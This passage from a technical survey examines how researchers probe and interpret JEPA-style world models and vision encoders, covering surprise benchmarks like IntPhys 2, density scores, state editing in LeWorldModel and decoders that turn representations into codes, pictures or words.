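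The choice of distance can also change which clip counts as more surprising. Suppose the prediction is off by (3, 0) for one clip and (2, 2) for another. The second clip is more surprising if we add up the absolute differences (4 versus 3), but the first is more surprising if we add up the squared differences (9 versus 8). V-JEPA is trained with absolute differences, which is a sensible reason to use them here, but they may not give physical violations more weight than changes in lighting.

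### A harder benchmark

V-JEPA had nearly solved the first IntPhys test, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic one, *IntPhys 2*. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with detailed backgrounds, and the camera moves in many of them. In every video, something passes out of sight.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a pile of bricks on it. The two possible clips show the ball bouncing off the bricks and rolling straight down the clear path. The two impossible clips show it rolling straight through the bricks and suddenly changing direction on the clear path. If a model's error were simply higher whenever a ball changed direction, it would be higher for the impossible clip without bricks but for the possible clip with them, and the model would score 50%.

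The table gives accuracy in percent. Cosmos is a video generator that predicts vectors produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
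| Cosmos | Autoencoder vectors | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Every model is close to chance on the new test. The held-out scores are fairer than the main-set scores, which are the best of about a dozen settings. Even V-JEPA 2's 56.4% could be luck, since guessing on the 172 held-out pairs would give a score at least that high about 5% of the time. People rated each video by itself, which is harder than comparing two.

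Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues class as a pixel predictor, came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on the first IntPhys benchmark. This counts against the idea that only JEPA-style prediction gives a useful surprise signal.

Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is one reason for the drop. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, and if an object disappeared before the context began, the predictor has no information about it. Using fewer frames per second makes the context cover more time but also makes motion jerkier and harder to predict.

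These scores are from August 2025. Punzo and colleagues later trained a probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder, and it did much better than chance on the same benchmark. The encoder may therefore contain some of the information without it affecting surprise much, although a probe trained on labelled examples can also learn shortcuts.

### Where the error comes from

The total error over the whole picture can be higher for an impossible clip for reasons unrelated to the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) maps the difference in error between matched possible and impossible clips patch by patch. In one example from the Physical Concepts dataset, the error where the violation occurred was higher for the impossible clip. In an example from IntPhys, three models, including V-JEPA 2, had a higher error there for the possible clip. The paper tentatively attributes this to motion at that spot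 in the possible clip but not in the impossible one. A moving ball is harder to predict than an empty floor, so making the ball vanish can lower the error. The differences also extended beyond the region of the violation. These are only two pairs, but they show that the error is not always higher where a person would see something strange.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a small JEPA that predicts the results of actions. The paper reports that the model's prediction error rises in three simulated environments when an object jumps to a random position. The jump changes the picture abruptly, so it is easier to detect than an object that fails to reappear from behind a screen.

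An encoder can also miss an event altogether. If it outputs the same vector for a red ball and a blue one, a change of colour adds nothing to the error. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* finds that, in linear models, JEPAs favour features that strongly influence the prediction, which is a reason to expect such gaps. V-JEPA's failure on colour changes in GRASP might be an example, but finding out whether the encoder or the predictor is responsible would require a probe for colour.

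### Estimating how common an image is

Measuring surprise requires a prediction and an outcome, but JEPA-SCORE, proposed in *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), needs only the encoder and one image. It estimates how common such images were in training. The score relies on training that pushes representations toward a standard Gaussian, which LeJEPA's SIGReg penalty does explicitly.

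Nearly all vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions have almost the same length, so they lie close to a sphere and cover it evenly. To spread its outputs evenly, an encoder has to pull common kinds of image apart and squeeze rare ones together.

Suppose images vary along a single line, with 90% of them between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2. If the encoder must spread its outputs evenly between 0 and 1, it has to map the common images to the range from 0 to 0.9 and the rare ones to the range from 0.9 to 1. Its slope is therefore 0.9 among the common images and 0.1 among the rare ones, which matches the density of images in each region.

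For a real encoder, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It contains the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the image along different perpendicular directions. The score adds up their logarithms:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σₖ.

If the encoder stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and halves another, it doubles the area, and the score is log 4 + log 0.5 = log 2, or about 0.69. A higher score means a more common image.

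On artificial data with a known distribution, the score correlated with the true log-density at between 0.64 and 0.94. Balestriero and colleagues then applied it to DINOv2, two versions of I-JEPA, and MetaCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Within ImageNet's bird classes, birds in flight scored as typical and seated birds as unusual. All the models gave largely the same images the highest and lowest scores. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies scored lower than ImageNet photographs, most clearly for the models trained on more data than ImageNet's standard set.

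The agreement between models suggests that the score measures something real, though perhaps not only how common an image is. A bird in flight often has plain sky behind it, while a perched bird often has leaves and branches, so the score may partly reflect how simple the background is. Handwritten digits are even simpler but score low, so simplicity is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing the score with a basic measure of visual detail would help separate the effect of simplicity from that of how common an image is.

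The theory is exact only for an encoder that has fully minimized its loss. I-JEPA and DINOv2 have no explicit Gaussian penalty, and Das and Chaudhari found that even LeJEPA's representations are not fully Gaussian. The theory also doesn't determine which of two images is more common if they have the same representation. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score in a setting closer to the theory, using an encoder trained with SIGReg to find typical and unusual patterns of gene activity in single cells. The score also takes a lot of computation, and *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes computing the singular values as impractical inside an image generator that works in many steps.

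### Comparing two forecasts with the same actions

A world model for a robot should make nearly the same forecast whether or not its camera image is slightly noisy. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, measure this directly. They give a frozen model a short recording and a noisy copy of it, run the predictor forward eight steps from each with the same actions, and compute the distance between the two forecasts:

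ACPC = √( Σ dₖ² / 8 ),

where dₖ is the distance after step k. The measure doesn't require the true outcome, but it limits how much the noise can affect the error. Suppose the forecast from the clean recording is 2 units from the true outcome, and the two forecasts are 3 units apart. The noisy forecast must then be between 1 and 5 units from the outcome, so its error differs from the clean one by at most 3.

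An and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated control tasks, where noise reduced its success rate by 22 to 75 percentage points. They then tried to predict how much the noise would change the model's forecasting error. Adding the eight-step measure made these predictions 56% less wrong than using only the noise level, the distance between the encoder's outputs, and a one-step comparison. It also did 51% better than the best version with wrong or shuffled actions, so the benefit doesn't come merely from looking further ahead.

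A small distance between forecasts can also mean that the encoder produces nearly the same representation for every input. When An and colleagues removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel's training, the representation collapsed and success on a navigation task fell from above 96% to 33%. Yet this version had the best consistency score of all those compared, because its forecasts barely changed with the input.

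Their remedy is a second measure, the share of cases in which recordings of different states lead to forecasts that differ by clearly more than noise alone would produce. This was about 97 to 98% for the working versions and 7% for the collapsed one. The consistency measure comes from the model alone, but the check needed to trust it requires labels, such as an object's position, to identify which recordings show different states.

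### Filling in hidden patches

Most users discard a JEPA's predictor after training. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *The JEPA Predictor*, kept it to fill in missing parts of photographs. They hid a rectangle in the middle of each image, encoded the visible patches, and had the predictor output vectors for the hidden ones. A linear probe, trained on images with the same amount hidden, then classified each image from the average of all its vectors.

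With 77% of the image hidden, only a border one patch wide remains. In this condition, adding the predictor to I-JEPA's encoder raised the score from 75.9% to 98.1% on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, and from 14.6% to 40.7% on 120 dog breeds.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested whether something simpler, such as smoothing, could explain the gain. They filled each hidden patch with the average of the five most similar visible patches. With 77% of the image hidden, the predictor scored 25 points higher than this averaging. They also had a masked autoencoder fill in the missing pixels and then encoded the completed image. With 56% hidden, this scored 81.9%, compared with 97.8% for I-JEPA's predictor. Part of that difference may come from the encoders, since without any filling in, I-JEPA scored 89.6% and the masked autoencoder 81.8%. When the hidden patches were scattered at random, I-JEPA's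 encoder did well alone and the predictor added almost nothing.

I-JEPA's predictor also improved CLIP's score on partly hidden images. Nguyen and Nguyen used 500 images to fit a linear map from CLIP's vectors to I-JEPA's. With 77% of each image hidden, CLIP scored 73.6% on ImageNet-9 on its own, 71.6% with the map alone, and 97.1% with both the map and the predictor.

I-JEPA's score with the predictor rose slightly as more of the image was hidden, from 97.3% with a quarter hidden to 98.1% with 77% hidden. Hiding more of an image can't add information about it, so unless the rise is chance, the predictor's vectors are probably easier for a linear probe to use than the encoder's. The scores for dog breeds, which fell as more was hidden, are therefore a better guide to how much the predictor can infer.

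V-JEPA 2's predictor also raised accuracy on ImageNet-9 with 77% of each image hidden, from 82.2% to 97.6%. But its outputs arranged the information differently from the encoder's vectors for the full image, and were so far from those vectors that they would have seemed uninformative if judged by squared distance. This is another reason to be cautious about surprise, which relies on this kind of distance, although this result is from still images, not video.

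The patches a model fills in can provide some of the information that prediction error leaves out. If a ball rolls behind a screen, a probe trained on the predictor's outputs could estimate where the model places the ball, and an engineer could compare that estimate with where the ball reappears. The probe would still need labelled examples, and it could estimate only the properties labelled in them.

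## Editing the internal state of a small world model: LeWorldModel

A probe can estimate where a model places a hidden ball. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher can edit the representation and see how the output changes. A language model outputs readable text, but a JEPA outputs another vector, which the researcher still has to interpret.

### LeWorldModel and Push-T

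LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, which makes it convenient for this kind of experiment. Its encoder turns each video frame into a state vector with 192 entries. Its predictor takes the states of up to three recent frames, along with the actions, and outputs the next state. The training loss combines squared prediction error with SIGReg.

In the Push-T task, a small round arm, seen from above, pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. To plan, LeWorldModel samples 300 sequences of actions and predicts where each one leads. It keeps the 30 that end closest to the state of a goal picture, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this up to 30 times.

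The training data for Push-T are 20,000 recordings of expert play, without position labels. Even so, the *LeWorldModel* paper reports that the predictions of linear probes on the state correlate at 0.97 with the arm's true position, 0.99 with the block's position and 0.90 with the block's angle. With small nonlinear probes, all three correlations are at least 0.99. The state therefore contains the main facts about the scene, but changing one of them may also change the others.

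### Three ways to edit the state

In 2026 the blogger orikabeli, in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, tried to edit LeWorldModel's internal state on a laptop. The study is small, and its scores come from ten fixed frames in which the arm and the block are both near the centre. All the edits were to the encoder.

To measure the effects of the edits, orikabeli trained five small networks to read the two positions and the block's angle from the state. Each had an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. An edit's selectivity score is the ratio of the change in the intended reading to the changes in the others. If an edit moves the arm's reading by 100 pixels and shifts the others by 20, its selectivity is 5. An edit that changes everything equally scores 1. orikabeli also used a separate decoder to turn the edited states back into pictures and check that the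 scene still made sense.

Linear steering worked for the arm. Ridge regression fits weights β so that β · z predicts the arm's position from the state z. Adding a multiple of β to the state shifted the arm's position reading by 60 to 340 pixels, depending on the size of the multiple, and the decoded scene stayed coherent.

A simpler method subtracts the average state for frames with the arm on the left from the average for frames with the arm on the right. Its selectivity levelled off at about 2. This is surprising because, according to the post, such differences work at least as well as probe directions in language models. They also looked like a promising way to steer V-JEPA 2. The selectivity is probably limited because frames with the arm on the right tend to have the block on the right too, so the difference between the averages includes some of the block's position. Regression can separate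 the arm's position from the block's if the state stores them along different directions.

The gap between the two recipes is more likely a sign that the state falls short of a standard Gaussian, which SIGReg aims for, than that SIGReg changes the geometry in a way that favours regression, as the post guesses. In a standard Gaussian, both the regression weights and the difference between averages are proportional to the quantity's covariance with each entry. The two recipes would then give the same direction for any quantity that is a linear function of the state. Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA's encoders also fall short of a standard Gaussian.

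Activation patching also moved the arm. For this, orikabeli copied the vectors of selected tokens from a donor frame into the encoder's run on another frame. The method seemed not to work at first because it also transferred the block's angle from the donor frame. With donor frames matched for block angle, edits that moved the arm left reached a selectivity of 5.49.

The third method, clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder, failed. Clamping means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. The autoencoder had 768 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on 15,000 of the encoder's vectors. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, three mainly tracked its horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Switching off the "block" features changed other quantities more than the block's position. Autoencoders with more features didn't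 help, and neither did clamping several features at once or editing individual patches.

This is fairly weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. With 64 active features for a vector of 192 entries, the code is hardly sparse. The DINOv2 dictionary used an average of eight for 768 entries. An autoencoder with that much freedom can reconstruct its input well without isolating anything, and orikabeli's versions for patches reconstructed theirs with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. The training set was also tiny. By comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) describes training on 24.6 million token vectors per pass.

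### Why the block would not move alone

With all three methods, every edit that shifted the block's horizontal position shifted the arm's by nearly as much. According to the post, this is because the block moves in the training data only when the arm pushes it. The encoder therefore never had to learn to separate the two, and no edit after training can add that separation.

The training data probably matter, but this conclusion goes too far. The readout networks recover both positions from the same state almost perfectly, so the state distinguishes them. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so it has no access to the block's movement. It is affected by which combinations of positions occur in the data, and the arm changes position without the block whenever the two aren't touching.

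An ordinary correlation between the two positions could produce the same result. Suppose the state is a perfect standard Gaussian and both positions are linear functions of it. Suppose also that the arm's horizontal position typically varies by 100 pixels and the block's by 50, with a correlation of 0.5. Steering one position by its typical variation then shifts the other by half of that other position's typical variation. Moving the arm by 100 pixels moves the block by 25, for a selectivity of 4, while moving the block by 50 pixels moves the arm by 50, for a selectivity of 1. This is much like the pattern in the experiment, and the asymmetry requires only that the arm's position varies more than the block's.

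If both steering directions in this example have length one, subtracting half of the arm's direction from the block's gives a better edit, which moves the block by 37.5 pixels without moving the arm. LeWorldModel's real state is less tidy, but this correction would be an easy way to test the claim that no edit can work. The post doesn't report trying it.

Two other explanations are possible. When the arm and the block are both near the centre, a shifted block may overlap the arm. No real frame shows that, so the edit may target a state that doesn't exist. SIGReg could also be the cause, as orikabeli suggests, because it spreads the variance evenly without giving the encoder a reason to represent objects separately. *LpWM* (2026) introduces a similar world model whose states are sparse instead of Gaussian, and suggests that they are easier to interpret. Repeating the edits on that model would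 help show whether SIGReg is responsible.

The most direct test of the data explanation, proposed by orikabeli, is to fine-tune the encoder on new frames in which the arm and block are placed independently. But the training objective may also matter. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save a simulator's exact state and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing). They then train the model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. On a model of LeWorldModel's type, this reduced the error in the predicted effect of an action by 28.4% relative to a model trained on the same runs without the comparison, so the improvement came from the objective. They measured predictions and didn't try to edit the state, so it remains unclear whether their training would make the block editable.

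### Does the predictor use what the readouts find?

Even the successful edits to the arm are weaker evidence than they seem, because orikabeli checked them only by applying the readout networks to the encoder's output, and did not test the predictor, to keep the study small. A stronger test would run the predictor from the edited state. If the edit really moved the arm, the forecasts should show the arm pushing the block from its new position.

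The same weakness affects a comparison between layers. A linear probe could recover the block's horizontal position after the first of the encoder's 12 layers, with an R² of 0.73, against about 0.20 for an untrained network. Yet edits were hardly more selective than a random baseline until the tenth layer. The post attributes this delay to SIGReg. A simpler possibility is that early edits pass through more layers, where attention can dilute an edited token with information from unedited ones, whereas an edit near the end reaches the readouts almost unchanged.

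Even when a probe can read a quantity, the predictor may not handle it correctly. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three LeWorldModel networks trained on Cheetah, a simulated running task. A linear probe could read the speed of the torso with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then applied matched actions in the simulator and in the model, and compared their effects on speed after five steps. The model's predicted effects had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, where always predicting no effect would score 0.

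The predicted change in the whole representation was close to the real one, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that determines the speed reading was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. The probe was imprecise, explaining only 13 to 20% of the variance in the effects even on the states of real frames. The failure was also less consistent on another task, where one network in three did worse than predicting no effect. Still, an edit could give a perfect result on a readout network and lead to a wrong forecast.

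### One direction or dozens?

Joseph and colleagues needed to edit about 20 probe directions in V-JEPA 2 to change the direction of motion read by a separate probe. When orikabeli applied their method of repeatedly removing probe directions to LeWorldModel, the arm's position remained partly readable until about 21 had been removed, but editing a single direction was enough to move the arm. The number of directions that contain traces of a property therefore does not reliably indicate how many must be edited to change it.

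Position and motion may still differ in how many numbers they need. A horizontal position is one number, but a direction of motion is an angle, which needs at least two (its sine and cosine) to avoid a jump at 360 degrees. That would explain two directions in the internal state, but not 20.

Alam trained a probe at layer 5 of VideoMAE on 216 videos, then steered the model's judgments of physical plausibility by adding the probe's normalized weights to every patch token. However, the same probe also measured the result. The method comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers call such a direction a concept activation vector. Before any edit, the probe classified about three quarters of the test videos as impossible.

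The edits Alam made before layer 5 are more informative. They caused the probe to classify every test video as impossible, so their effect persisted through up to five layers of the network. But Alam reports no comparison with edits of the same size in random directions, which might have had the same effect.

Alam also trained separate probes for three physical principles. The directions for continuity and solidity were 86 degrees apart, and the direction for object permanence was about 76 degrees from each of them. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within about four degrees of perpendicular, so the 86-degree angle is close to chance, while the 76-degree angles suggest a modest overlap.

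The question is easier to settle in models whose outputs people can read. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a model of two colliding discs. Its hidden state also has 192 entries, but it works with numerical positions and velocities instead of pictures. To find directions for changing one component of one disc's velocity, they compared 1,024 pairs of hidden states, with and without such a change, and took the few directions that captured most of the difference. They then edited the state once and let the model run for 12 steps without further input.

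One or two directions weren't enough, but four were. The procedure also succeeded on two of three newly trained models, while random edits of the same size failed on all three. Liu and Chen warn against treating the four directions as four physical variables. But the edits could change four velocity components, two for each disc, so four is about the smallest number of directions one could expect.

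Their other measurements may help to reconcile the small and large counts. They estimate that after a single step, less than 3% of the edit's effect was still within the four directions, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. Removing probe directions one by one from later states might therefore reveal traces of velocity in dozens of directions, even though editing four was enough to change it.

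This model had an advantage over LeWorldModel because its training data included runs in which only one velocity component changed. That is roughly the kind of data orikabeli thinks the block needs. Liu and Chen also trained models without these runs but didn't test the four-direction edit on them, so the results don't show whether the extra data were necessary. Tests of position edits were inconclusive because the model passed the basic test with the intended edit, a random edit or no edit.

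Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, edited the internal vectors of three models that generate video, so the effect of each edit can be seen. They chose random seeds for which the generated ball rolled left, and pushed the vectors towards "right". In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than a text prompt asking for rightward motion. The prompt worked for 30% of seeds in one model and 4% or fewer in the others. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right.

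The edit used a different vector for each token, and adding the same vector to every token didn't work. This may be another reason V-JEPA 2 seemed to need so many directions, since the linear probes applied to it took only an average over a clip's tokens as input.

| Study | What the edit changes | Directions | What judges the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| orikabeli | Position of the arm | 1 | Separate readout networks |
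| Joseph and colleagues | Direction of motion | About 20 | A separate probe |
| Alam | Physical plausibility | 1 | The probe that supplied the direction |
| Liu and Chen | Velocity of a disc | 4 | The model's next 12 steps |
| Kneifl and colleagues | Direction a ball rolls | 1 per token | The generated video |

The two studies that evaluated the edit by the model's own later output both succeeded with a fairly simple intervention. Neither model is a JEPA, so these results don't refute the finding about V-JEPA 2, but they make it more likely that the large number in that finding comes partly from the choice of directions and from using a probe to evaluate the edit.

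### One set of tools for different world models

Each of these groups built its own way of editing a model and measuring the effect, so their results are hard to compare. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library meant to solve this problem. Existing tools for language models don't support a robot's actions or forecasts over many steps.

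WorldModelLens requires every model to have four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state by one step, supply a starting state, and sample a state from the encoder's output. Five optional functions decode the state into an observation, predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, choose an action, and estimate the value of a state. DreamerV3, which learns from rewards, has all five optional functions, and I-JEPA has none. Each analysis checks which functions a model has and skips any that are missing.

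For activation patching, the library copies a vector from a clean run into a corrupted one and computes a recovery rate:

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

Here m is any measurement of the output. If the arm's position reads as 300 pixels in the clean run, 100 in the corrupted run and 250 after patching, the recovery rate is 150/200, or 75%. The library limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a patch that moves the arm the wrong way, to 60 pixels, scores 0, the same as a patch with no effect.

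The formula works for any model, but the researcher must choose m. Suppose the clean output is (3, 4), the corrupted output is (0, 0) and the patched output is (3, 0). The patch recovers 100% as measured by the first entry, 0% by the second, and 20% by the distance from the clean output, which falls from 5 to 4. A reward model's predicted reward is an obvious choice for m, but I-JEPA has no such output.

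Challagundla and colleagues demonstrated the library on I-JEPA's predictor, but the result they report concerns attribution, not patching. They used integrated gradients on the model's own prediction loss to test whether the visible patches that receive the most attention also affect the prediction most. The rankings by attention and by attribution agreed only weakly in all four layers, and just one layer showed a modest positive correlation. An attention map is therefore a poor substitute for attribution in this model, though integrated gradients only estimates the effect of changing a patch.

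The library is at an early stage, and the paper reports results only for I-JEPA. The library's most useful function for the problems in this section is probably intervention replay, which reruns a recorded sequence with an edit in place and measures how the model's forecast changes. With LeWorldModel, this would show whether the predictor uses an edited arm position. The forecast would still be a list of 192 numbers, so the researcher would need a readout network or a decoder to find the arm's predicted position.

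## Attaching a decoder: discrete codes, pixels and words

A decoder is a second model, trained to turn another model's frozen representations into something people can read, such as a string of codes, a picture or a sentence. It can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, whereas a readout network that estimates the position of LeWorldModel's arm gives only the one quantity a researcher chose in advance.

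The difficulty is that the decoder learns things of its own. If a language model attached to V-JEPA 2 correctly describes someone washing a cup, some of the description may come from what language models know about kitchens. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls this the attribution problem: when the combined system does well, it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the encoder. (The term has nothing to do with attribution maps.)

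### Eight codes for V-JEPA 2

Liu tries to avoid the problem with a decoder that knows almost nothing. A vector quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest of a few learned vectors, called codes. If the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the vector (0.9, 0.4) becomes code 1. The study has four steps:

1. The frozen Large version of V-JEPA 2 encodes short clips of five actions, with about ten clips per action. Each clip gives one vector per token.
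2. A trained linear layer shortens each vector from 1,024 entries to 256, and the result is rescaled to length one.
3. The quantizer assigns each vector to the nearest of eight codes, which it learns without action labels.
4. Each clip receives the code that is most common among its vectors.

Liu then took pairs of actions and compared how often each code occurred in one action and in the other. Mutual information measures how much knowing a clip's code reduces uncertainty about its action.

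| Pair of actions | Intended contrast | Clips with code 5 | Reported mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | Grip | 100% and 90% | 0.036 bits |
| High jump and kite flying | Shape of object | 100% and 90% | 0.036 bits |
| Archery and marching | Rhythm of motion | 100% and 70% | 0.117 bits |

The largest value is 3.9% of 3 bits, the most that eight codes can carry. Because code 5 dominates every action, Liu concludes that V-JEPA 2 has a compact core shared by all actions, which includes things like gravity and how human bodies move. Liu also concludes that actions differ only by small shifts within this core.

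The percentages need correcting. Telling two equally common actions apart takes only one bit of information, so the maximum is 1 bit, not 3. The reported values also match a calculation with natural logarithms. Converted to bits, they are about 0.052 and 0.169, so the code supplies up to 17% of the one bit needed.

A bigger problem is the small number of clips. With ten clips per action, 90% and 100% differ by one clip, and 70% and 100% differ by three. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of 1 and 0.21, so none of the three differences is significant. The study reports p = 0.000119 for each of the two 90% results, from a chi-squared test that counts every clip 16 times. Liu acknowledges that the tests treat parts of the same video as independent observations, and that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos.

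The only baseline was thirty random-noise inputs, which gave a mutual information of about zero. The study reports that real videos exceeded this by a factor of 3.6 million. That factor comes from dividing 0.036 by 0.00000001, a constant in the formula that prevents division by zero, so it does not measure the strength of the effect.

Structure in the codes can come from the videos as well as from V-JEPA 2's training. Liu argues that it must come from training, because the encoder is frozen and the quantizer never sees a label. But an archery range and a bowling lane differ in colour and lighting, and even an encoder with random weights preserves such differences. In the simulated collisions discussed earlier, an untrained vision transformer did almost as well as V-JEPA 2 when the camera was fixed. Repeating the study with an untrained encoder would show what training adds, and shuffling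 the action labels would show how often the codes differ between actions by chance. Liu did neither, and leaves the shuffling test to future work.

The evidence for a shared core is also weak. The quantizer used five of its codes about equally often across all the vectors, so code 5 can't account for most vectors. It dominates the clip labels because the analysis keeps only the most common code in each clip. If code 5 covered 35% of every clip and no other code covered as much, every clip would be labelled 5, even if the other 65% varied widely between clips.

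Some of the compactness may come from the quantizer. The linear layer is trained only to bring vectors closer to their codes, and it could do this perfectly by sending every vector to the same point. JEPAs have to avoid the same collapse, and the codes did collapse in two of the three settings Liu tried.

### Pictures from a representation

Pictures contain far more detail than eight codes, but generating them takes a decoder that has learned a lot about what the world looks like. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They trained it on ImageNet photographs, with each photograph's representation as a guide. Different noise leads to a different image, so the model can generate any number of samples from one representation.

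Details that stay the same across samples decoded from one representation are probably in that representation, and details that vary probably aren't. Suppose an encoder records a ball's colour but not its position. Given the representation of a red ball, the decoder will draw a red ball in every sample, but in different places.

Bordes and colleagues applied this to DINO, SimCLR and other self-supervised models built on a ResNet-50. Users normally keep the backbone and discard the last few layers, called the projector, as they do with DINO's head. The models are trained to produce matching projector outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image, so one might expect the representation to lose information about size and colour.

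The projector's output did seem to lose the background colour and whether the picture was in black and white, but samples from the backbone kept both, along with the animal's size and pose. Linear probes also do better on the backbone, by about ten percentage points on ImageNet. The training loss can therefore be a poor guide to what the layers below it contain, so theorems about an optimal encoder may not apply to a real one.

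Samples from a supervised ResNet-50 varied more in background and style. This fits the earlier finding that training with labels gives images of the same class similar representations.

The attribution problem affects both halves of the reasoning. If a representation records only that a picture contains a cow, and nearly every cow in the decoder's training photographs stands on grass, then every sample will show grass and an observer will wrongly conclude that the representation contains it. The remedy is to change the detail in the input and draw new samples. Bordes and colleagues enlarged objects, removed colour and shifted the picture. The samples changed with size and colour, so that information must have passed through the representation, but they didn't change with vertical shifts.

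The opposite mistake is to assume that the encoder discarded a detail that varies across samples, when the decoder may simply never have learned to use it. We can check this by passing the samples back through the encoder. If a cow on the left and a cow on the right get nearly the same vector, the encoder really does discard position. Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their vectors were to each sample's. The original photograph's average rank was 1.00 for DINO, 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for the supervised network. This is a good check because it relies on the encoder under study and not on which pictures the decoder tends to produce. It is fairly loose, though, since a sample can be closer to the original than to any other photograph and still have lost fine detail.

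They also used the decoder to see the effect of editing a representation. Starting from a photograph of a dog in clothes, they found the entries of SimCLR's representation that were most often active in similar photographs and set them to zero. The samples then showed clothes without a dog. When they replaced those entries with values from a photograph of another dog, that dog appeared in the clothes. These images are much easier to interpret than a shift in a vector, but no real photograph has the edited representation, so part of what they show may be an artifact of giving the decoder an unfamiliar input.

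Later work handles the decoder's knowledge in different ways, one of which is to hold it constant. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed images from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families of models that differ only in their training objective. SigLIP is trained to match images with text, and SigLIP2, which adds image-based tasks, retained significantly more image information. A decoder's general knowledge of photographs should help both families about equally, so the difference between their reconstructions is better evidence of what the models retain than the quality of either set alone. The study also found that rotating the representation changes the colours in the reconstruction in a predictable way.

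Another option is to use a decoder that has not been trained on photographs. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructs images from DINOv2 with Deep Image Prior, which fits a new image-generating network to each representation, so the only biases it adds come from the network's design. However, Bordes and colleagues found that this approach gives low-quality images, and with CLIP it often produced a single flat colour. A blank picture from this method is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks information about the image.

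Decoders can also show where information is stored. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructs pictures from DINOv2's four register tokens, without the patch or class tokens. The examples include a cinema's lighting and a heron among foliage. This fits the evidence from the 32,000-feature dictionary that registers hold properties of the whole image. But the decoder was trained on ImageNet-100, which has only 100 classes. If the registers encoded only the presence of a heron, the decoder could still add typical foliage based on its training. Placing the same bird against different backgrounds would test this.

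### Borrowing CLIP's words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose vectors can be compared directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used this to attach words to models that had never been trained on text. They passed ImageNet photographs through both a model and CLIP's image encoder, then fitted a linear map from the model's vector z to CLIP's vector:

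CLIP vector ≈ Wᵀz + b.

One can measure how well a photograph matches the phrase "in a tree" by mapping the photograph's vector into CLIP's space and comparing the result with CLIP's vector for the phrase.

This gives the model something like the table of words it lacks. Suppose the map sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ + z₂, z₂), and CLIP's vector for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). The match, before adjusting for length, is 0.6(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8z₂ = 0.6z₁ + 1.4z₂, so "red" corresponds to the direction (0.6, 1.4) in the original model's space. The same calculation works for any phrase.

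Moayeri and colleagues kept the map linear to limit how much it could change the meaning of its input. But because it learns to predict CLIP's vectors, it might still rate every photograph of a koala as "in a tree" just because koalas usually are. Comparing photographs within a class helps check for this. With a self-supervised DINO model, the photographs that scored highest for "in a tree" clearly showed the animal in a tree, while the lowest-scoring photographs of the same classes didn't. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the map captures more than the class.

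The method can find only what CLIP represents, which may leave out much of what a video model encodes about motion. CLIP's image and text vectors also occupy separate regions, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes while using the same kind of map. A score is therefore more useful for ranking images than for deciding whether a single image shows the concept.

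### Training a text encoder for a frozen model

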